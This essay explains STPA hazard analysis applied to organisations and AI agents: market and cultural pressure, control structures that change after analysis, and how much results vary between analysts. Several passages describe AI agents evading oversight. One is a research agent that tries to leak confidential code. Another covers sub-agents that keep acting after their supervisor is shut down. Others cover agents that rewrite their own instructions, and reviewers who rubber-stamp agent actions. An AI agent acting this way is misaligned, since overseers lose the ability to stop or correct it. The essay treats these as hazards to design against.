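Suppose an AI company has a named officer who can pause a model. The officer may hesitate to do so when a rival is about to release a better one. The rival gives no orders inside the company and does not appear in its control structure, yet it may affect the decision more than anyone who does. Markets, races and workplace cultures put this kind of pressure on people, and an analyst has to decide where it belongs in an STPA.

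### Who counts as a controller

Leveson and Thomas offer a test for telling control from influence. A controller makes decisions to reach a goal and has authority over whatever it controls. Usually it also supervises, watching the results and stepping in when they are wrong. Being able to trigger a response is not enough to make something a controller. But control can be indirect, so a manager who only assigns priorities is still a controller, even if the staff ignore those priorities.

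A board that sets a release date can be a controller in an STPA control structure because it wants the product released, has authority over the staff, and hears about their progress. Competition between companies can't be a controller because, although each company has goals, the competition itself has none and nobody reports to it.

Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, an MIT thesis on human factors in STPA, gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing rushed the aircraft out because the Airbus A320neo threatened its market share. Airbus influenced Boeing but did not control it. Boeing's managers took a control action when they chose to deal with a known design flaw by changing the automation instead of the aircraft's basic design. Harrington writes that the aircraft's components had gone through hazard analysis, but the management structure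 behind that choice had received very little.

Culture is harder to place in a control structure, and the handbook is not entirely consistent about it. Its introduction lists culture among the "social controls" that can keep a system safe, but culture fails the handbook's later test for a controller because it has no goal and gives no orders. The two passages are compatible if culture is something controllers use, as when a director rewards people for reporting mistakes. But that reading leaves out most of the culture in most workplaces, which nobody designed.

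The handbook uses Edgar Schein's definition of culture as the shared values and deep assumptions on which a group bases its decisions. In STPA's terms, culture is then part of the decision rule and process model that many controllers share. One bad assumption can mislead the reviewer and the manager at the same time, much as a flaw in the language model shared by the internet provider's agent and monitor could affect both.

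### A target that reviewers cannot meet

The provider's operations manager wants faster refunds and tells the reviewers to decide every request on the day it arrives. A careful review takes 12 minutes, so one reviewer can handle 40 requests in an eight-hour day. If 120 arrive in a day, the reviewer has only 4 minutes for each. Reviewers must write a reason to reject a request, but they can approve one with a single click. They start approving requests without reading them, and the company pays some refunds that customers are not owed (H-1).

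An analyst could record this pressure in four places:

| Where it goes | Entry | What leads the analyst to it | A fix it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control action of a named person or body | The manager sets a same-day target when more requests arrive than the reviewers can read [H-1] | Applying the four types to "sets targets" | Check the reviewers' capacity before setting a target |
| A controller's goals and beliefs | The reviewer wants to avoid missing the target and believes that the agent is usually right | Asking what the reviewer is trying to achieve | Judge reviewers on wrong approvals as well as speed |
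| A cause in a loss scenario | The reviewer approves a refund unread because of pressure to close cases | Asking why this approval was wrong | Have a colleague recheck a sample of approvals |
| A disturbance from outside | A rival promises same-day refunds, and customers come to expect them | Asking what outside events could upset the system | Hold excess requests overnight and tell the customers |

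The four types of unsafe control action lead the analyst only to the control action. "Sets targets" is already in the provider's control structure, so the analyst has to consider it in step three, and each of the four types yields at least one unsafe case. If the manager sets no target, customers may wait for weeks (H-2). The manager may also impose the target before new reviewers have finished their training, or keep a holiday target in place after the temporary staff have left.

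The analyst still needs the right context, and H-1 doesn't include the number of requests each reviewer receives. Harrington describes a real case with the same difficulty. An insurer thought that too many of a hospital's patients were being harmed by adverse events in their care, so it stopped paying for the extra treatment those events made necessary. The insurer meets the test for a controller because it had a goal and authority over the payments. But the hospital made up the lost income by treating more patients with the same staff and equipment, and adverse events increased. An analyst with "stops paying" in the table would have had to ask when that is dangerous, but would have found the answer only by including the hospital's budget in the context.

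### Pressure inside the controller

If the analyst doesn't list the target as a control action, it can come up only in step four. When a request contained everything the reviewer needed, approving it unread belongs to class 1 of Thomas's four classes, but that classification doesn't identify the target.

Harrington makes the target easier to find by changing the generic model of a controller. Thomas's model includes the controller's current mode, which suits a vending machine that responds differently before and after payment. For people, Harrington replaces the mode with the current goal. In one example from the thesis, hospital managers want fewer missed laboratory results, so they require clinicians to acknowledge every result within an hour. The clinicians want to avoid a reprimand and get into the habit of marking results as acknowledged before properly evaluating them, which would make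 the policy appear to work in the managers' figures.

The thesis turns research on human behaviour into 113 templates for loss scenarios, ten of them about goals. One describes a controller who gains by maximising something other than what is best for the system, and who may even know that the action is unsafe. Another describes a manager who gives an instruction meant to improve performance and doesn't realise that the staff will meet it through an unsafe workaround. An analyst could identify the unread refunds using either template.

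Harrington also notes that when employers make their staff compete, people may stop trying to do the work well and try instead to outdo their colleagues. This suggests that an analyst can include a race without treating it as a controller, by giving each competitor the goal of finishing first and asking how that goal could affect each of its control actions. For the provider's reviewer, this covers rejections as well as approvals, whereas a cause written into a single loss scenario applies only to that scenario.

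The templates are still a checklist drawn from what researchers already know about people, so they make the search wider without making it complete.

Mylius records commercial pressure as a cause, in an analysis of an AI company whose research agent might leak confidential code. The unsafe control action is that the team running the safeguards shuts the agent down too late after a leak attempt. In the loss scenario, the team detects the attempt but lets the agent finish some high-priority research under closer monitoring. Mylius gives four causes:

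- The company's research goals conflict with its security rules.
- The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring is enough.
- Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research leaders resist.
- The people deciding underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

STPA's four types of unsafe control action account for the late shutdown, but the analyst had to think of the pressure without a prompt from the method. Mylius lists 14 entities in and around the system but leaves out the research leaders, so their orders have no row in the table. If those orders had a row, an analyst would write "the research leaders keep the agent running when it has tried to leak code". The timing column would also lead the analyst to consider the leaders ordering a restart before anyone has finished investigating, a danger the published scenario doesn't mention.

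### Culture as a list of requirements

In the handbook's chapter on organisational and social analysis, the analysts study culture before they draw a control structure. They interview managers, engineers and, if possible, customers, promise them anonymity, and ask why the organisation misses its goals. The worked example combines findings from several real companies, whose details are confidential. It concerns products that come out late and over budget, not accidents.

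The interviewees describe unrealistic contract budgets, project managers who skip formal checkpoints to stay on schedule, and management that highly rewards heroic rescues of troubled projects. The analysts restate such complaints as principles for the culture, turn the principles into requirements, and look for the person in the control structure who is responsible for each. For example, the principle that engineering decisions should not depend on the schedule becomes a requirement that somebody other than the project manager decides whether a project has passed a checkpoint. A higher authority settles any dispute. When the analysts trace the requirements for quality and safety, they find that the company rewards project managers more for meeting schedules and budgets than for meeting these requirements.

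This procedure replaces "the culture puts speed first" with actions that particular people take, such as awarding a bonus or approving a checkpoint. This is an improvement because an analyst can examine a bonus in the same way as a refund. But analysts find the problem mostly through the interviews, and the four types contribute little. The chapter recommends a formal STPA only "where useful". It does suggest one for a company that manages risks badly, and includes "pressure from management to downgrade risks on important projects" in a list of possible causes that ends in "etc."

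Leveson, who wrote the chapter, reports that STPA identifies such risks much more effectively than brainstorming by experienced employees, but gives no figures. Interviews can also miss assumptions that everyone in a group shares, because people are less likely to mention these than a pressure they resent.

### Pressure that builds over years

*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) combines STPA with a second kind of model to study the public water supply in Ontario, Canada. In its control structure, the provincial government controls three ministries through budgets, laws and the appointment of their heads. A budget cut is therefore a control action, and an analyst can ask when it would be unsafe.

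The second model represents the pressure to cut budgets. It uses *system dynamics*, a method for drawing and simulating how quantities raise or lower one another over time. Its three building blocks are reinforcing loops that amplify a change, balancing loops that counteract it, and delays between a cause and its effect.

In the water model, pressure to save money and reduce red tape weakens oversight. Training gets worse and inspections become less frequent, so the risk of contamination rises. Eventually more people fall ill, the public turns against the cuts, and oversight recovers. This is a balancing loop with a long delay. Until people fall ill, the cuts appear harmless, which encourages further cuts. The pressure itself is an exogenous variable, meaning it affects the rest of the model but nothing in the model explains it.

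The provider's same-day target could work the same way. Closing times improve within a week, and the manager sees them in the weekly figures. Few customers complain about being overpaid, so the wrong refunds may go unnoticed until a year-end audit. By then the manager may have tightened the target twice. A table of unsafe control actions can include "the manager tightens the target when reviewers already approve refunds unread", but the loop shows why a sensible manager would do it.

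However, system dynamics has no equivalent of the four types, so analysts have no way to check that they have found every loop. Leveson says that modelling all of a system's dynamics is usually impractical and that the challenge is to choose the relevant parts. In the Ontario study, she could use a detailed inquiry into the accident to choose them. The study doesn't show that someone working before the accident would have chosen the same loops.

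### Whose error it is

That accident happened in May 2000 in Walkerton, a town of about 4,600 people. Heavy rain washed bacteria from manure into a well, 2,300 people fell ill, and seven died. The two brothers who ran the water system had not chlorinated the water properly and had falsified records. The provincial government argued at the inquiry that the manager or the local utility was solely to blame.

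The inquiry rejected this argument, and Leveson's control structure helps explain why. The province had cut the environment ministry's budget by 42 per cent and laid off 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored water and enforced the rules. It had also closed its testing laboratories without legally requiring private ones to report bad results to the authorities. The laboratory that found the bacteria thought its results were confidential and told only the water manager, who concealed them.

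The best argument for attributing pressure to named controllers is that it shows what someone could change. "The province does not require laboratories to report contamination" identifies a law that somebody can pass, while "a political mood hostile to regulation" identifies no specific action. In this case, naming controllers also extended responsibility beyond two men at a well to several levels of government.

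The objection is that the naming has to stop somewhere, and whoever is at the top of the diagram then gets blamed for pressure that anyone in that position would face. The provider could reprimand and replace its operations manager, but if the rival still promises same-day refunds, the new manager may well set the same target. An analyst can test for this by asking whether a competent replacement would do the same. If so, a rule for the manager will probably not last.

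A simple calculation shows how a race can produce this result without anyone making a mistake. Suppose two providers compete, and their yearly profits in millions of dollars depend on how they review refunds:

| | The rival reviews carefully | The rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| The provider reviews carefully | Each earns 10 | The provider earns 6, the rival 12 |
| The provider hurries | The provider earns 12, the rival 6 | Each earns 8 |

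The provider and its rival each earn more by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both reviewed carefully. This can happen even if each manager's process model is accurate. The companies lack a controller above them both, such as a regulator that sets a minimum standard for reviews.

An analyst who draws the boundary around one company, as Carlucci and colleagues did, will miss that gap. The analyst also can't assume that competition always makes companies less careful. Harrington points out that airlines share safety lessons with their rivals because an accident at one airline reduces ticket sales at all of them.

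With both providers inside the boundary, the analyst can add a row for the missing regulator and mark its controller "absent", as Carlucci and colleagues did for duties without a named owner. The entry would read "nobody sets a minimum standard for reviews when providers compete on speed [H-1]". This is an ordinary "not providing" entry, and it avoids blaming the operations manager for the race. But the row can't be derived from the four types of unsafe control action alone, because someone has to notice that the two companies are racing and decide that a body with authority over both could exist.

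## Control structures that change after the analysis

Suppose the internet provider finishes its STPA in June. By December the vendor has replaced the language model, an engineer has given the support agent new tools, and reviewers who used to read every large refund approve most of them at a glance. The three changes damage different parts of the June analysis:

| Change | Example | Still valid | Needs judging again | Missing |
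|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controller behaves differently | The vendor installs a new model | All four unsafe control actions in the refund row | The agent's loss scenarios and test results; the manager's refund limit | Causes that only the new model has |
| New links or controllers | The agent can change customers' bank details and start other agents | The old refund entries, for the old agent | "Issues refunds" and "suspends the agent" | Rows for the new commands and the new agents |
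| Weaker practice | Reviewers approve out of habit | Every unsafe control action | Every scenario in which a reviewer was the safeguard | Possibly nothing |

### A new model in the same place

Whether a control action is unsafe doesn't depend on how the controller makes decisions, as with the car that must brake for a pedestrian. A duplicate refund costs the company money whichever model issues it, so all four entries in the refund row still apply when the model is replaced.

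The loss scenarios do depend on the model. For example, the old model may have always waited for the warehouse to confirm a return, while the new one accepts a customer's photograph of the parcel as proof. The June tests were run on a model that is no longer in use, and the monitor may be checking for the old model's mistakes. *From Silos to Systems* reports this as a recurring class of loss scenarios in its case studies, in which safeguards don't keep up with updates, retraining or wider use.

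The rule that the unsafe actions survive has one exception. The agent is also the controlled process in the loops above it, so a new model can make a previously safe command from above unsafe, as it did with the manager's $500 limit.

Analysts can also treat the change as a control action. The provider's table already has a row for the vendor replacing the model, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* likewise treats data scientists' modification of a model as a control action. Carlucci and colleagues derive the constraint that, after a change, the system must detect whether a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards were set up for and, if so, either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. To comply, the provider would need to measure those capabilities before customers discover them.

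### New tools and new agents

A new tool adds cases to the analysis and can also require old ones to be judged again. The restricted version of the support agent had 44 commands and six yes-or-no context variables, which made 5,632 cases. A 45th command, "change bank details", adds 2 × 2⁶ = 128. But the judgment about refunds now also depends on whether somebody has just changed the customer's bank details, and this seventh variable doubles the total to 2 × 45 × 2⁷ = 11,520. Most of the extra cases are trivial, since bank details don't affect, for example, a standard message about routers. But "issue refund" has to be judged again, even though the refund tool itself hasn't changed.

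Agents that start other agents can also defeat an existing safeguard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone shuts down their supervisor agent. In the same way, the provider's monitor could correctly suspend the support agent while its sub-agents kept issuing refunds. The analyst needs rows for starting and stopping each sub-agent. The paper recommends passing the stop signal down to sub-agents and giving each one narrower powers than its parent.

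Some agents change the control structure themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers agents that install plugins or rewrite their own instructions, so the agent making the next call may differ from the one somebody approved. Authority can also change while every component stays the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that moves from testing to deployment, where its actions have larger consequences. STPA can handle this if the analysis includes the phase of the work as a context variable.

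### Approvals that become routine

When practice weakens, the diagram stays accurate but the work it represents gets worse, as in the gradual erosion that Carlucci and colleagues studied with FRAM. The table already included "The reviewer approves a refund that the customer is not due", but this now happens more often.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' submissions did not get smaller, which the study presents as evidence that the work did not get easier. But size is a poor measure of quality, and some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

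A better test is to plant mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, they missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and habit made them miss more.

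Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. Some of them may be changing how they supervise the agent, not just paying less attention. If so, an analyst would have to add "interrupts" to the diagram and ask when an interruption would come too late.

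Anthropic responded by changing the control structure. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans used an automated classifier by default to check each action in place of the user. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands from the experiment. An STPA done in July, with the user as approver, would have no row for the classifier letting a dangerous command through or returning control to the user after blocking three actions in a row.

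### Leveson's leading indicators

In the final part of Leveson's STPA, analysts ask how each control could weaken over time. They design against this where they can, and record the assumptions that the rest of the analysis depends on. People in the organisation then review planned changes before making them and run checks to detect unplanned ones.

Companies have long looked for general warning signs that apply across an industry, such as the maintenance backlog that Leveson (2014), in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, gives as an example. An *assumption-based leading indicator* is specific to one design. Leveson and Thomas define it as a warning sign that an assumption is broken or dangerously weak, or that its validity is changing. The procedure is roughly as follows:

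1. Collect the assumptions behind the goals, hazards, control structure, unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and known limits of the safeguards. Numbers are a good clue. The requirements for TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, assumed at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles over a period of 20 years.
2. Design *shaping actions* that keep an assumption true, such as a physical interlock.
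3. Prepare *hedging actions* in case it fails anyway, such as an automatic shutdown.
4. Choose *signposts*, the future events that should trigger a check. For TCAS, one is a reduction in the distance that aircraft must keep from each other.
5. Check other assumptions during operation through audits, surveys or automatically collected data.
6. For each indicator, write down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false.
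7. Make named people responsible for checking and acting, if necessary outside the project, and revise the list periodically and after any accident it failed to predict.

Writing the response in advance matters because people tend to explain away a warning that conflicts with their other goals.

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. The designers of the control structure had assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS if it contradicted the controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. According to the handbook, the centre had for some time been leaving only one controller on duty at night, and the airline involved had long failed to provide that training. An audit could have revealed either problem before the collision.

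A signpost can also be a change in the work. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes a hospital that introduced a new surgical procedure requiring a medication that the nurse had never needed to give in similar cases. Nobody told her, and the standard conversation between doctor and nurse before surgery did not cover it. The hospital had three such incidents before investigators identified these causes. The signpost "first use of a new procedure" could have triggered a review of that conversation.

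The provider could write one indicator for each kind of change:

| Assumption | Check | When | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent waits for the warehouse before refunding a deposit | Replay 500 old cases | When the model version changes | The agent only drafts refunds, and a person sends them |
| The agent has only the tools in the June analysis | Compare the two lists automatically | Each time the agent starts | Software blocks the new tool until someone has judged its rows |
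| Reviewers read what they approve | Mix 20 wrong requests in with the real ones | Every month | A second person checks large refunds |

In a presentation, the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) distinguishes between assumptions that were wrong from the start and those that became wrong later. The monthly check would find both kinds, as Anthropic's experiment did.

### Keeping up with AI deployment

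TCAS's designers expected their traffic assumption to hold for 20 years, but assumptions about AI agents can stop being true within weeks. Anthropic commissioned tests of two companies' coding agents, using the versions current on 17 July 2026. By the time it published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of the safeguard under test. Permissions also change quickly. By June, 49.5 per cent of active users of Anthropic's command-line tool had written a rule allowing some commands without a permission prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

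Repeating the analysis may be practical for a small system. If an STPA takes 26 engineer-hours, like the one at Google, repeating it every two weeks would take 676 hours a year, or about a third of one engineer's time, not counting the time to test each new model. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls rechecking everything "a strong baseline" for agents whose plans keep changing, and suggests partial checks when a record shows what each change affects. STPA's links from hazards to loss scenarios could provide such a record.

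Someone still has to notice the change. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes recording an agent's tools, credentials, memory and other powers at each release, because many dangerous changes appear in that record before they cause an incident. *Authorization Architectures* suggests also tying the agent's credentials to its exact configuration, so that any change cancels them until someone approves the agent again. This is awkward for memory, because the support agent may store something new after every conversation, which would cancel its credentials each time. But if the check ignores memory, it will miss a careless note that says "identity confirmed".

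Neither method can detect a tired reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue and moving people between tasks.

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) uses STPA to design a program that would monitor Amazon's warehouse robots as they work. In one loss scenario, a change in lighting lowers a robot's perception accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months. In another, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the response delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds without any part failing. The program would slow or stop the robots when it detected such changes, and a drop of more than 5 per cent in a safety indicator would require an investigation within 24 hours.

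That threshold may be too loose. The design requires the robots to detect at least 98 per cent of hazards, but a 5 per cent drop from 98.2 would leave detection at about 93.3 per cent, so it could fall well below the requirement without triggering an investigation. The system is still a proposal, and its field trials have not been scheduled. It would also monitor only the kinds of change included in its design. If the robots gained a new command, a person would have to add the row.

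### Harel's objection

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that STPA's more basic limitation is its assumption that engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so nobody can examine them all. Contexts also keep changing while the system runs, especially when AI components change their behaviour.

Twenty yes-or-no variables do make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. But if analysts know which variables matter, they can merge states whose differences don't affect whether a command is safe, as Thomas does with "either" in the door table.

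The argument about changing contexts is partly right. When a train stops, it moves from one row of the table to another, and the analyst has already judged both. But the table has no row for a new command or a newly relevant condition, and leading indicators help only if someone recorded the assumption that failed.

Harel's main example looks more like an omission present from the start than a control structure that changed after the analysis. In Kandahar in 2001, a battery change reset a military GPS unit, replacing its target coordinates with its own position. Batteries always need changing, so an analyst could have asked what a battery change would do before anyone used the device.

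As an alternative, Harel proposes that designers define a limited number of scenarios and the actions allowed in each. The system would check continuously that all its parts were working to the same scenario, and would switch to a safe mode if it couldn't identify one with confidence. This would improve how the system handles unforeseen situations, because it would default to caution. But people still have to define the scenarios in advance, and the system has to recognise when none fits. For example, after the support agent gains access to bank details, a fraudulent refund request could still look like an ordinary one. Harel acknowledges that the approach needs to be formalised and validated empirically.

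### Putting a date on the claim

A coverage claim needs a date, a version and a list of the changes that would void it. Anthropic does something similar for its test results, in a footnote that names the two software versions and warns that a newer release could change the findings. The provider's claim might read: "On 5 June 2026 we judged 5,632 cases for 44 commands and six variables, drawn from three hazards, with model version 4 and a $200 limit." It would then list what voids each part:

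- A new model version voids the agent's loss scenarios, its test results and any judgement based on its past record.
- A new tool, agent or connection voids the count of cases until someone has judged the new rows and any old rows they affect.
- A new hazard voids the claim that the table covers every hazard that matters.

If a language model helped with the analysis, the claim should also give that model's version and instructions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found two relevant hazards in its own tool: results silently attributed to different model versions, and governing rules that change between runs.

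The claim also needs an expiry date, because reviewers can stop reading requests without any change to the system's version number. The provider could let the part of the claim about its reviewers expire after three months unless the reviewers pass another test with planted requests.

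## How much STPA results depend on the analyst

A coverage claim is based on one team's work, even if it has a date and a version number. If the coverage came from STPA itself, a second competent team with the same documents would find nearly the same unsafe control actions. The two lists would differ if the coverage came mostly from the analysts, and an assessor would then need to know who did the analysis as well as when.

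Researchers test this by measuring two properties. *Reliability* is how consistent the results are, either between analysts or across repeated analyses by the same analyst. *Validity* is how closely the results agree with a reference result, such as an expert's analysis. If two analysts produce conflicting lists, at most one list can match the reference, so poor reliability limits validity. Good reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because two analysts can agree with each other when both have forgotten the internet provider's phone staff.

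### Where judgement enters

Carlucci and colleagues name four interpretive steps in their use of STPA and similar methods: identifying losses, drawing the system's boundary, deciding what counts as a controller, and grouping loss scenarios. Analysts also have to choose context variables, judge individual cases and decide when an explanation goes deep enough. Two careful analysts of the provider's support agent could make these choices differently:

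| Step | Choice | One analyst | Another analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which losses count | Money and privacy | Also injury to customers |
| 2 | Who is a controller | The customer only supplies messages | The customer can dispute a charge, so she is a controller |
| 2 | How finely to divide an action | "Messages customers" | "Gives advice" and "promises a refund" |
| 3 | Which conditions matter | Whether the company has already paid | Also whether somebody has just changed the bank details |
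| 3 | Whether a case is hazardous | A refund one day late is hazardous | It is only annoying |
| 4 | When to stop asking why | The account record was out of date | The older billing program updates the record only at night |

The four types of unsafe control action don't determine any of these choices, and the early choices affect the results most. If two analysts disagree about a late refund, their tables differ in one cell. But if only one of them treats the customer as a controller, the other's table has no rows for the customer's decisions.

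### Agreement in workshops

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compares STPA with two other methods that analyse whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Participants applied the methods on two occasions, and the researchers compared each person's results across the two occasions and against a reference. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

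The experiment measured how consistent each analyst was, not whether analysts agreed with each other. The closest evidence on agreement between analysts concerns CAST, a method for investigating accidents that uses the same accident theory as STPA. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety and human factors practitioners analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian. They attended two workshops four weeks apart. At each, they received training, practised for half an hour and then worked alone for an hour.

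The researchers supplied the control structure and 17 factors that had contributed to the crash. Participants only had to match each factor to one of 14 control and feedback links and then classify it as a type of control or feedback failure. The researchers treated one analysis as a prediction of another and counted hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. They combined the counts into a correlation:

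r = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

An r of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. Suppose analysts A and B each judge the same 100 cases. A marks 40 as unsafe, B marks 35, and 20 cases are on both lists. If we treat A's list as a prediction of B's, there are 20 hits (H), 20 false alarms (FA), 15 misses (M) and 45 correct rejections (CR), so r is about 0.26.

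The CAST results were higher than that, but well short of the 0.8 that the researchers considered a strong correlation:

| Comparison | Same link | Same type of failure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 participants, each with their own earlier work (means) | 66% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 10 experienced participants with one another (medians) | 61% | 56% | 0.49 |

Participants agreed with their own earlier work about as much as experienced participants agreed with each other. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the ten experienced participants were compared only after the second round of training. Still, much of the disagreement seems to come from unstable judgement, since people changed their own answers within a month.

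Agreement between STPA analysts could be higher or lower than this. Only two of the 30 participants rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high, and experienced analysts might be more consistent. But STPA analysts have to draw the control structure and think of the causes themselves, so they have more opportunities to differ.

The scoring can also exaggerate disagreement about what to fix. If two analysts attach the same factor to different links, the method counts one miss and one false alarm, even if both would recommend the same repair. The correlation rises with the number of harmless cases, too. If A and B had produced the same two lists from 1,000 cases instead of 100, they would have agreed on 945 harmless ones, and r would be about 0.52. STPA tables can contain many trivial cases, so a high correlation could hide substantial disagreement about the dangerous ones.

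Some evidence suggests that analysts agree more when they use a method with a control structure, such as CAST. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, agreement between analysts was significantly higher for CAST than for the two other methods, which scored 0.31 and 0.34. The paper also cites a comparison by Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson of four independent analyses of South Korea's Sewol ferry disaster. The causes that analysts identified overlapped by 65 per cent with CAST and 38 per cent with AcciMap, one of the other two methods. Neither study shows how well STPA analysts agree when they predict accidents, and Thomas gave no figures for his claim that the four scenario classes make results more repeatable.

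### Experiments against fault trees and FMEA

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers list how each component can fail and trace the effects. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis.

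The students formed three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS. For each method, they had two hours of training and two hours to find safety requirements for the software. These are the average results:

| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Time |
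|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The percentages in the second column describe the relative lengths of the three lists. They add up to exactly 100 per cent, so either the lists never overlapped or the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. If the researchers had counted each shared requirement only once in the total, the percentages would add up to more than 100. STPA's 44 per cent is therefore its share of all the known requirements only if the lists never overlapped.

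The students found about 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, a statistically significant difference. They also spent 23 per cent more time on STPA, so they found only about 10 per cent more per minute. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner reasonably argue that thoroughness probably matters more than speed for dangerous systems. But the students might also have found more with FMEA if they had spent longer on it.

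The experiment can't show how much STPA results vary between analysts, because only one group used each method on each system. The students in each group first wrote individual lists and then merged them. Comparing the seven individual lists would have measured agreement directly, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored the merged ones.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) counted the overlap between two analyses of the same car collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, who had experience with safety-critical systems, then applied FMEA using the same documents but without looking at the earlier results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated that they had spent about the same time.

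The STPA analyst found 22 hazards. Eleven matched results from the FMEA, which also produced eight that STPA missed. The two methods found similar numbers of software hazards, though STPA gave more detailed causes. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods deliver similar results.

That conclusion seems generous when only 11 of the 30 hazards were on both lists. But the differences could come from the methods or the people, because each analyst used only one method. To separate the two effects, at least two people would have to apply STPA independently to the same system.

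### Estimating what two analysts missed

The overlap between two analyses can give a rough estimate of how much both missed, even without a complete list to compare them against. Ecologists use the same calculation, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Take analysts A and B again, with 40 and 35 unsafe control actions and 20 in common. B found 20 of A's 40, which is half. If B is equally likely to find any unsafe action, then B's 35 are also about half of the total:

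N = 40 × 35 / 20 = 70

Together they found 40 + 35 − 20 = 55, so about 15 are still unseen. Even if the estimate's assumptions hold, lists this short give a 95 per cent range of roughly 56 to 83 for the total.

The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find an action whether or not A found it. If the analysts think alike, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 unsafe actions, but 30 of them depend on details of the billing system that neither analyst knows. If A and B search independently among the remaining 70, we would expect them to share 40 × 35 / 70 = 20. The formula again gives 70, which leaves out the other 30.

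Shared training can also increase the overlap between two analysts' findings. If they have 30 findings in common instead of 20, the estimated total falls to about 47, of which they have already found 45. This could mean that the analysis is nearly complete, or that both analysts learned from the same worked examples and checked the same places.

Other errors push the estimate up. If A specialises in software and B in human behaviour, their lists will overlap little even if both analysts are thorough in their own fields. False entries also raise the estimate. If five of the entries that only A found and five that only B found are not dangerous, the corrected estimate is 35 × 30 / 20 = 52.5, not 70.

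In the collision-avoidance study, the estimate is sensitive to which hazards the analysts judge to match. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 19, with 11 in common, so the formula gives a total of 38, with eight unseen. The second analyst added one of the 11 matches when reviewing the first analyst's comparison. Without it, the estimate would have been about 42, with 11 unseen. Two of the STPA hazards also matched two FMEA entries each, so counting from the FMEA side gives 13 matches out of 21 entries and a total of about 36.

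Both analysts may also have missed a whole class of hazards. Sulaman and colleagues classified none of the 30 as human error, and suggest that this is because the system involves little human input. But the system warns the driver and deactivates its automatic braking when the driver intervenes, so a driver who responds to a warning by braking too gently could be dangerous. The formula can't estimate the number of such hazards if neither analyst was looking for them.

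Using more analysts can help catch hazards that only some of them miss. Dallat and Salmon found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that individuals performed poorly with Net-HARMS, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the individual analyses. Experts then reviewed the "false alarms" and judged that some might be credible risks. This is also a reason for caution about measures of validity, since they penalize an analyst for finding a real danger that is missing from the reference.

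*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* points out that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as correct findings. Pooling is still often worthwhile in hazard analysis, because a reviewer can discard a false entry in a few minutes but can't discuss a hazard that nobody wrote down. It becomes less worthwhile when the list contains thousands of entries and reviewers stop reading carefully.

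### What an audit can check

Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources, and they present their own results as one defensible application of each method. They consider this variation normal for qualitative methods, which rely on analysts' judgements and "make those judgements auditable rather than ... eliminate them". On this view, STPA results can differ between analysts as long as a reader can see how each analyst reached them.

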